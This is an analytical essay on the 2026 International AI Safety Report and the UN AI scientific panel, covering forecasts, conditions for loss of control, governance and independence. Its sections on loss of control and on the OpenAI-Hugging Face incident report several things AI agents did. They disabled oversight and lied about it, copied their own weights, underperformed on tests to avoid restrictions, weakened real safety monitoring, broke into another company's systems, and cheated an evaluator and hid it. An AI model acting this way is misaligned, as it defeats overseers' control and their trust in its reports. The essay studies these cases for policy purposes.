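In the chapter on capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues state as fact that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and that growth at this rate is "technically feasible" until around 2030. They also state that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months. At the end of 2025, the best systems succeeded four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person half an hour. If the doubling continued, the length of tasks they could complete at that success rate would reach about five hours by the end of 2027 and 58 hours, or seven working days, by the end of 2029.

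The International AI Safety Report is much less definite about whether the trends will continue. It describes possible paths ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration, with "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". Experts disagree about whether AI's progress in mathematics and programming will extend to fields such as law, where answers are harder to check automatically. They also disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. AI agents did better than people at two-hour research engineering tasks but worse at eight-hour ones, and these tests left out much of what makes research slow, such as unclear goals and long waits for results.

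To make the range of opinion usable, the writers borrowed four scenarios from the OECD, which considers all of them plausible.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with substantial human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can operate a computer but cannot robustly learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
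| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster between 2000 and 2020 |

The scenarios have no probabilities. This let contributors with opposite expectations accept the same table, but it also lets a government plan for whichever scenario it finds convenient. At the launch, Bengio advised preparing for all of them. That is sensible for cheap measures but of little help with expensive ones, for which a finance ministry needs to know whether the chance of acceleration is 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

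Outside forecasts fill part of this gap. In a pilot study, participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Much of the difference between the groups therefore seems to come from superforecasters' doubts about whether AI will become that good at research.

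The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave even odds that AI would score 55 per cent by 2027, and 75 per cent by 2030, on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. The best score Bengio and colleagues give for the whole set is about 25 per cent. The experts also expected AI to use 7.4 per cent of American electricity by the end of 2030.

The chapter's summary puts growth in training compute by 2030 at 125-fold, while its main text puts it at about 3,000-fold if the recent trend continues. Fivefold annual growth gives a 125-fold increase over three years (5³) and a 3,125-fold increase over five (5⁵), so the two figures probably cover different periods. An official who relied only on the summary would report a figure about 25 times smaller than the one in the main text.

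### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report states that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", but that expert opinion on the future risk "varies greatly". Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring it will notice dangerous behaviour in time. The report does not give a probability or take a side.

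The International AI Safety Report breaks the dispute into parts by naming three conditions that would all have to hold before people lost control of an AI system.

The first is the system's ability to hide what it is doing, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut it down. Researchers had seen early forms of such behaviour in laboratories. In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. A model in the same study copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks.

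A capable system would also need a tendency to use its abilities against people's wishes, which it could acquire without anyone intending it. Researchers once trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach a location rather than to get the coin. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers better.

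Finally, people would have to put the system where it could do damage. An agent that manages a cloud computing platform could create new machines for itself, while a chatbot that answers customers' questions lacks the access to do so.

This breakdown is probably the most useful part of the chapter because it separates questions that tests can settle from those they cannot. Evaluators can measure abilities, at least roughly. Tendencies are harder to measure because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored worse than usual on ability tests when given information that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. People decide where a system operates, so a government could limit AI agents' access to power grids without first deciding whether Hinton or the sceptics are right.

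The main weakness in how the International AI Safety Report describes disagreement is that it rarely says how many experts hold each view, so "some experts" could mean a tenth of the profession or nearly half. One table lists what "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do, with no survey or vote to support the phrase. The report also doesn't tie words such as "plausible" to fixed probabilities, whereas the IPCC does this for "likely".

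### The evidence dilemma

This edition of the International AI Safety Report is organised around the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma is acute for AI because systems change from month to month, while studies of their effects take longer and major laws usually take years.

Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. Some governments decide which models need extra oversight by how much computing power developers used to train them. This was reasonable while developers improved models mainly by training them for longer. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by giving it more computing power each time it answers a question, which these rules do not cover.

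The risk of waiting for proof is clearest for biological weapons, because proof that a model helps a novice make one might come only from an attack. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that they would give such help. The companies released the models with extra safeguards.

Whether a government should act now or wait for proof of a danger depends partly on how likely the proof is to come too late. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, the danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and a real danger does 20 units of harm unless the precaution is in place. If the government waits, it pays for the precaution only if the danger is real, but there is a 60 per cent chance that the proof comes too late. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.1 × (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.24, compared with 1 for acting now, so acting now is better. If the chance of being too late is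 only 30 per cent, the expected cost of waiting falls to 0.67 and waiting is better.

The answer can also depend on how likely the precaution is to work. Suppose a measure designed today has only a 50 per cent chance of working, while one designed after the evidence is in will certainly work if it is in time. Acting now then costs 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 2, so waiting is better even with a 60 per cent chance of being too late. All these numbers are invented, but the example shows that two governments can agree on how likely a danger is and still disagree about when to act.

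One way to ease the dilemma is to decide in advance how to respond to certain evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises particular safeguards once a model reaches a defined level of ability. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage risks from more capable models, typically including such commitments. The idea is good, but it relies on tests to show when a model has reached the defined level, and a model that performs worse when it recognises a test may not trigger the safeguards.

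The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, also made this argument in its first report in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### A narrower scope

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The 2026 edition omits these topics to focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific evidence is most limited, and because the UN panel can cover the broader effects. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis had proposed a similar division of labour in 2024.

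The narrower scope avoids duplication, but it makes the report harder to write, because experts disagree most about frontier risks. It may also make the report less relevant to some governments. The report says that probably fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In one study it cites, AI models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday American culture but only 12 per cent of questions about Ethiopian culture. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asked for fair access to computing power and data, which is a different priority from preventing loss of control.

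The change is less drastic than it sounds, because the edition still has sections on employment and on how AI affects people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Both topics matter to countries that build no advanced models.

### Findings that events have overtaken

Several of the edition's findings about AI's abilities were out of date within ten months. The comparisons below use METR's November 2026 measurements, published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

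| Finding in the 2026 edition | Later events |
|---|---|
| Most experts agree that AI cannot solve mathematical problems that require novel insight | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI and released in November 2026 |
| The best systems succeed half the time at software tasks that take people just over two hours | METR measured up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |
| The length of such tasks doubles about every seven months | METR found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months |
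| Models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratories | In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened its real safety monitoring |

AI improved faster than the trend predicted, even by the stricter standard of four successes out of five. By that standard, AI could complete tasks of half an hour at the end of 2025. If that length had doubled every seven months, it would have reached 3.1 hours in the middle of 2027, but METR measured 3.1 hours in May 2026. These results also rule out the OECD's first scenario as written, in which AI hardly improves after 2025, although progress could still stall at a higher level.

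The International AI Safety Report warned that it was a snapshot of a fast-moving field and said that the seven-month trend might change. Its summary table was worded less carefully, because a reader could easily take "cannot" to mean a lasting limit.

The statement that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control is harder to judge. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel examined the incident in September. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people can reliably keep AI agents under control today.

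This apparent reversal within eight months, by two bodies that Bengio leads or helps to lead, is partly due to different definitions of loss of control. The UN panel's definition covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The 2026 edition reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. People did stop the agents in this incident, so the edition's statement may still be correct on its own definition. However, its reassurance that researchers had mostly seen such behaviour in laboratories looks outdated after this incident.

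### Criticisms and replies

In 2024 Ireland's representative on the advisory panel, Ciarán Seoighe, dissented from the tone of the interim report, which he thought too bleak. But before publication he had said that the report would be crucial to avoiding a late scramble to regulate AI, according to Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*. He was still Ireland's expert for the first full edition, as Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) notes.

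His concern was reasonable, since a minister who thinks disaster is inevitable has little reason to regulate. But a cheerful tone could mislead readers just as badly. The later editions address this partly by stating that AI has large benefits and that its course depends on choices people have yet to make.

A second objection is that the group of contributors is too narrow. Of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition, all who list an institution work at one in Europe or North America, except Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. None of the 18 companies that reviewed the draft was Chinese, although China produced about a quarter of the notable AI models of 2024. Several writers also come from organisations founded to study the risks of advanced AI, and they may be more inclined than other researchers to take those risks seriously.

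The panel and the senior advisers partly address this problem. China, Kenya, Rwanda, Brazil and Indonesia all have nominees on the panel, and two of the senior advisers are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. But advisers can only comment, while the writers choose what to include. The report could miss important evidence if, for example, Chinese developers know of failures that Western researchers have not seen, much as the Newfoundland cod estimates left out what inshore fishermen knew.

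Reliance on what companies publish is a more serious problem, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge it. Companies usually disclose little about their training data, and they use models internally that are more capable than any available to the public. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists cannot repeat the work. Much of the evidence on what the newest models can do comes from the companies' own documents, which the report marks with an asterisk in its citations to help readers discount them. An IPCC author who doubts a temperature record can usually find another set of measurements, but the writers of an AI report often have only the developer's claims. Outside testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute reduce this dependence for the models they get to examine.

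Others may find the report unhelpful because it makes no recommendations. Its sections end with "challenges for policymakers", which only describe the choices. On loss of control, for example, the report explains that keeping AI out of critical systems could reduce its benefits and that letting it in could increase the risk, but officials already suspected both.

The best defence of omitting recommendations is that they would probably have driven away some of the report's sponsors. China and the European Union regulate AI very differently, but each can nominate an expert to a panel that endorses no policy. Omitting recommendations also makes the findings harder to dismiss, since a government that dislikes regulation cannot reject them merely because it opposes an attached remedy.

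Bengio's own advocacy makes this separation harder to maintain. When the 2026 edition came out, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In a September 2026 speech on uncontrolled AI, he told the UN Security Council that the companies building the most powerful systems "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit to. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the chair's views, and the presence of Kapoor and Narayanan makes that believable. Even so, a government looking for a reason to distrust the report could point to its chair's speeches.

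### The American decision not to back the 2026 edition

The United States backed the first full edition, which named its Department of Commerce, but not the second. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The United States no longer has a nominee listed on the advisory panel.

Nobody has said publicly whether the United States objected to the content, and the department did not answer a request for comment. The decision also fits a wider retreat from international commitments, since the United States had left the WHO and the Paris Agreement the month before. The timing makes this retreat a somewhat more likely explanation than an objection to the content, but both could be true.

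The lack of US endorsement had little practical effect. Many of the writers work at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the draft. Because governments do not approve the text, the United States could withhold its support but could not stop publication or have a sentence removed. Under the IPCC's rules, a single delegation could have held up the summary for days.

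The symbolic loss was larger, because about two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States. A shared factual basis is less useful to other governments if the country with the leading companies has not accepted it. But backing the report would have committed Washington to little. The report states that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it, and their nominees only give technical feedback.

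American policy has since softened towards the UK AI Security Institute, which helps run the secretariat. The Trump administration had asked American companies not to give the institute new models before release, but it reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Early access matters more to the quality of the evidence than a name on a list of sponsors, because it lets testers outside the companies check the companies' claims.

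## The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political base than the International AI Safety Report, which began as a project of 30 nations, because the General Assembly created the panel and every UN member could vote on its members. Before that vote, governments and researchers had argued for years about whether states or scientists should control what such a body writes.

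### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. It started work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for joint projects rather than regular assessments of the science.

Interest revived in 2023. In July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a new AI body inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the IPCC, according to CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*. The atomic agency inspects nuclear plants and the aviation organisation sets technical standards, while the IPCC only assesses research. In October Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued in the *Financial Times* for a body like the IPCC, in which independent experts would tell governments what AI can do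 and where it is heading. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, made a similar proposal that month. The summit he hosted at Bletchley led to the International AI Safety Report.

The appeal of an IPCC-style panel for AI was that governments could agree on the facts before they argued about rules. The obvious objection was that it would be too slow. The IPCC's sixth cycle of reports ran from 2015 to 2023, and a cycle of that length starting at the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety would end in 2031.

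### One body or two

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published in August 2024 by Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and many colleagues, argued that no single body could be inclusive, fast and rigorous at once. A body that gives nearly 200 governments a say has to consult them all and cover the topics they care about, which takes years. To keep up with the technology, a body has to be small, and its scientists must be free to publish findings that governments dislike.

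They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would write a broad one over several years with its member states closely involved, much as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write a narrower one every year on the risks of the most advanced systems. The two groups could share advisers and hold joint events, but they would stay separate so that UN politics did not slow the scientists down.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues warned against a UN report written by scientists alone, because it might dilute the material on risk and would lack the political commitment that governments develop when they negotiate a text themselves.

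The UN chose independent experts for its scientific panel on AI. In September 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* recommended a panel whose members would serve in a personal capacity. UN members promised to set one up in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted the same month. While diplomats were negotiating the details, the Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested working groups and faster reports.

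The panel's design may reflect deadlock among governments as much as principle. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution. The resolution left the panel's working methods open, and unlike the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, the panel has no plenary of member states to decide how to prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest.

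### Resolution 79/325 and the choice of members

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Its main rules are these:

- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity.
- The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.
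- The panel publishes an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it can add thematic briefs.
- It covers only non-military AI.

More than 2,600 people from 140 countries were candidates for the panel, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). In February 2026, the General Assembly approved Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Guterres said the panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing" regardless of their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

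The 40 members come from 37 countries, including Russia, Iran and Israel. The United States, China and Germany have two each. Because members do not represent their governments, the American computer scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer serve on the panel even though the United States voted against the list. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

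States chose the panel's members, with 117 voting for them, but have no say over its text. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, a press release of September 2026, the panel states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. An official secretariat supports the panel but does not direct its scientific work. This arrangement avoids the line-by-line bargaining that removed most of the text on international cooperation from the IPCC's 2014 summary, but it also means that no government has accepted any of the panel's text.

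The panel covers only non-military AI, which probably made it easier for the major powers to accept. This excludes autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Military and civilian AI are hard to separate in practice, since a model that finds flaws in widely used software is as useful to an intelligence service as to a company repairing its own products. The restriction also keeps the panel from examining military rivalry, which may be one of the main reasons a state would refuse to slow AI development even if it knew exactly where the danger began.

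### What the Preliminary Report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. Ressa said at the launch that they wrote it in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. Her three main points were that progress is not slowing, power is concentrating and nobody can guarantee control.

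On progress, the panel cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be very hard for AI. The best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The panel also cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. By November, METR's figure for the doubling time was 3.6 months, already below that range.

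The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China has 15 per cent and all other countries together have 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. Most governments therefore depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. The panel adds that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions about governing AI.

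The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. The panel warns in its summary that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

Much of the report is about ordinary uses of AI, where the benefits depend on how people design and introduce the systems. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey, those who used a standard chatbot did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice than those without AI, and those whose AI tutor gave only hints and guided steps did 127 per cent better. But in a later test, those who had used the standard chatbot did worse than expected from their practice, which suggests that they had learned less than they seemed to.

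Language is another example. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which at least seven million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak, has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry in the region can use this warning immediately, whatever its officials think about superintelligence. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the panel's broad remit makes its work more relevant to countries that build no advanced models. Bengio said at the launch that member states had asked many questions about dependence and inequality when the co-chairs briefed them in June.

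The speed of writing probably explains a discrepancy between the panel's summary and its chapter on economics. The summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the chapter puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent of employment in the United States, compared with 1940. An official who read only the summary could mistake an American estimate for a global one.

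### Gaps in the evidence

The panel lists examples of questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy;
- what AI will do to employment;
- how far AI helps people outside governments to make chemical or biological weapons;
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle;
- what effects the global supply chain has, from mining to the disposal of old hardware;
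- whether existing rules and voluntary codes work;
- how millions of private conversations with AI affect a society.

The panel cites evidence that employment has fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It takes this contrast as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. But the two studies covered different groups of workers, so institutions may not fully explain the difference.

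More research would fill some of these gaps, but others exist because companies hold the data. The panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. It suggests that statistical offices will struggle to measure AI's economic effects unless developers give them access.

The list omits loss of control, although experts disagree about it more sharply than about most of the listed topics. The list only gives examples, so the omission does not prove that the panel considers the matter settled. It would still have helped governments if the panel had said which observations would suggest that the danger is more or less likely.

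### Whether the panel records disagreement

The panel describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement. It does this well in the chapter on economics, where it reports forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It attributes much of the difference to assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI and how labour markets absorb it. The panel also notes that experts disagree about how far AI was involved in some recent cases of election interference.

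The *Preliminary Report* describes the risk of loss of control as growing significantly but does not set out the dispute among experts. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had reported that opinion on this risk varied greatly and that some experts thought AI would never develop the necessary abilities, a view the *Preliminary Report* does not mention.

The way the panel reached agreement may explain this. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern" and the minimum on which all members agree, and said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Requiring agreement makes the published claims more credible, but it can hide how opinion is divided. Suppose 30 of the 40 members accept a claim and ten reject it. Governments will not learn of this split if the panel omits the claim or publishes a softer version.

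The report's disclaimer also conflicts with Ressa's description. It states that the text represents a broad consensus, that no member has to endorse every point, and that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably meaning "unanimous"). If members could disagree with individual points, the text is not just the minimum they all accept, and readers cannot tell which points members disputed. SAGO, the WHO's group on the origin of COVID-19, handled this better by recording which members objected and to what.

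The panel is also less neutral about policy than its co-chairs suggest. Bengio said that recommendations would politicise its work, and pointed to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Yet the report calls for legal incentives for companies to develop safer systems. It says the most urgent change in governance is a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems. It also calls a UN-based platform a promising place for talks between developers, states and scientists, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help. These policy proposals are sensible, but some would give the UN a larger role, and a government that distrusts the UN could cite them as a reason to doubt the rest of the report.

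### Two reports with the same leader

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and both deal mainly with general-purpose AI. They differ in these respects:

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | 33 writers, with the chair responsible for the final text | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
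| Main topics | Emerging risks at the frontier of AI's abilities | Those risks, plus health, education, farming, the economy, the environment, human rights, culture and children |
| Future progress | Four scenarios, from stalled to accelerating | Short-, medium- and long-term stages that end in self-improving systems |
| Loss of control | Reports that expert opinion varies greatly | Reports that the risk is growing |

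At the launch, Bengio stressed that progress might stop next month or continue exponentially, and that governments need plans for either case. The report conveys this range less well than the four scenarios do, because its stages all lead in the same direction.

The arrangement only partly follows what Pouget, Dennis and colleagues proposed. As they suggested, the UN took the broad topics and an independent team took the narrow ones, but independent scientists write both reports, and governments negotiate neither. The UN panel's warnings are at least as strong as those in the other report, so the fear that a UN panel of scientists would dilute the findings on risk looks mistaken so far, though their fear that it would lack political commitment is harder to dismiss.

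The UN panel's report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, including for its account of the evidence dilemma and for the point that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. The two reports also draw on much of the same research, so governments should not count a shared conclusion as confirmed by two separate teams. The UN panel adds the agreement of 40 people from 37 countries, most of whom had no part in writing the other report. This is useful evidence that the findings are acceptable to scientists in many countries.

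### The brief on the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It covers an incident between May and July in which AI agents undergoing cybersecurity training and evaluation at OpenAI exceeded their limits and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

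The panel's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research, according to the panel's web page. Without METR's investigation, the panel would have depended on the companies' accounts of their own failures.

The panel infers from this evidence that more capable agents may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. It also explains how training can produce unwanted goals. Because developers reward a system for high scores during training, it can learn to get those scores without doing the task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). Bengio argued in the press release that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside the laboratory. These conditions closely match those for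 loss of control in the International AI Safety Report, so the panel could compare a real incident with an existing theory.

The incident began at one company and reached another, which suggests that similar failures could cross national borders. No company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, so there is a good case for sharing reports, as airlines and regulators do after near misses. The panel describes such practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations.

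The panel declines to predict severe loss of control or to estimate its probability or timing. It notes that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others think them highly unlikely, and that "no reliable estimate" of their likelihood exists. The brief therefore records the dispute that the *Preliminary Report* had left out. The panel's statement about the lack of a reliable estimate is fair, because nobody has yet shown that forecasters can predict such events reliably. The panel adds that this uncertainty does not mean AI systems will stay controllable.

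The panel would need to know how many similar tests ended without trouble to judge how common such behaviour is, but companies seldom publish that number. The problem was probably not limited to OpenAI, since Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models during the same summer.

The panel had published only this brief by the end of September, and it seems to have published no others by early December. It plans more on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether existing rules work.

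### Misaligned models or careless companies

The sharpest criticism came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They argue that the brief blames a model for its company's failure. They say the system did what it was built to do, because the makers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few norms, making harmful shortcuts the logical result.

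They object to the choice of case for the same reason. They argue that by choosing an incident with AI agents and interpreting it as loss of control, the panel made poor security look like a new kind of danger that needs new technical remedies. As a result, who built the system and what incentives that company had to be careful became secondary questions.

The complaint about the brief's language is well founded. The brief describes agents as willingly risking their own reward for the benefit of the group, and compares their written reasoning to a human habit of believing what is convenient. Tucker and colleagues reply that this reasoning is only plausible output given the training data and the context, so readers should not treat it as a record of intentions. Other researchers think a model's written reasoning can help predict its behaviour, though not reliably. Either way, the panel did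 not need to attribute motives to the agents to show that they had evaded controls.

The panel anticipated part of this criticism. The brief explains that words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. It attributes the behaviour to companies' deliberate choices about training, evaluation and deployment, including what access they give the system. In the press release, the panel concedes that the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The panel therefore accepts much of the critics' account of the cause, but Tucker and colleagues answer that the rest of the brief is inconsistent with these statements.

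They would rather rely on corporate liability, which gives governments grounds to act without settling a contested argument about catastrophe. This is their most practical point, since a court can hold a company responsible for a break-in whatever the judge believes about the risk of human extinction. The brief does discuss civil liability as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs. It also discusses difficulties such as proving what caused the harm, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one company to pay. The last is a real limit, because the threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay.

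The two explanations are compatible. After an explosion at a chemical plant, a court may find that the operator stored a compound carelessly, and chemists will still want to know why it decomposed. Better security at OpenAI might have prevented the outside harm, but the agents' behaviour would still have been evidence about how training shapes AI systems. The critics' claim that the system worked as built is also a weaker objection than it seems, because most researchers use "misalignment" to mean that a system pursues the goal in its scoring rather than the one its makers intended.

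In July, Salvaggio (2026) had made a similar complaint about the *Preliminary Report* in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, but approved of the report's statement tracing harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. Both criticisms concern emphasis, which can affect policy. A government that sees the incident mainly as misalignment may fund research on training methods. One that sees it mainly as negligence may pass a liability law, though neither measure would make the other unnecessary.

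### Money and independence

Critics also question the panel's independence. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* notes that the report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. The report also doesn't explain how the panel settles its text when members disagree, or how it manages members' interests. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

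Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding. The brief on OpenAI was unflattering to the company, though Tucker and colleagues would reply that blaming the model serves the company's interests. A panel on AI would also struggle to avoid every connection with the industry, because companies employ many of the people who understand the newest systems. According to the panel's list, *Panel Members*, some members have a background in the private sector, and Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI.

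The IPCC's member governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for its authors in 2011, after the outside review that followed the error about Himalayan glaciers. The AI panel has no plenary to impose such a policy, but it could still publish its members' interests, its donors' contributions and its rules for handling disagreement before its next annual report. That report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

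## What governments did with the AI assessments

Between February 2025 and September 2026, governments held four large meetings on AI, each within two weeks of the release of one of the two assessments. None of the meetings produced a binding commitment. The most concrete international agreement of the period was a US-Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents, which the two governments negotiated between themselves.

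### The summits in Paris and Delhi

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out twelve days before the Paris summit of February 2025, but the French hosts were more interested in investment. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a meeting that focused on economic opportunity, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety".

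About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It praised the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and supported the planned UN panel, but did not mention the report commissioned at Bletchley. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vance argued that too much regulation could stifle the technology, while the British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and said too little about national security. Neither government objected to the report's findings.

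The second edition appeared about two weeks before the Delhi summit of February 2026. According to Common Dreams (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that countries needed "facts we can trust" that they could share, and named the new UN panel as the place to start. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

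More than 80 countries endorsed the summit's declaration, as India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had hoped. They included China and the United States, although Common Dreams had expected Washington to stay out. The declaration offered voluntary initiatives, so endorsing it required little of governments, and they did not have to accept the report's findings.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

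The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue alongside the UN panel, which presented its *Preliminary Report* to the full meeting. Brookings reports that the organisers had spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, training and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

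The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so the meeting left states with no new obligations. At a private Brookings event two weeks later, several participants were fairly positive about it. They thought the panel had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building, and some saw the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract. The General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's members serve until 2029.

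### The Security Council meeting

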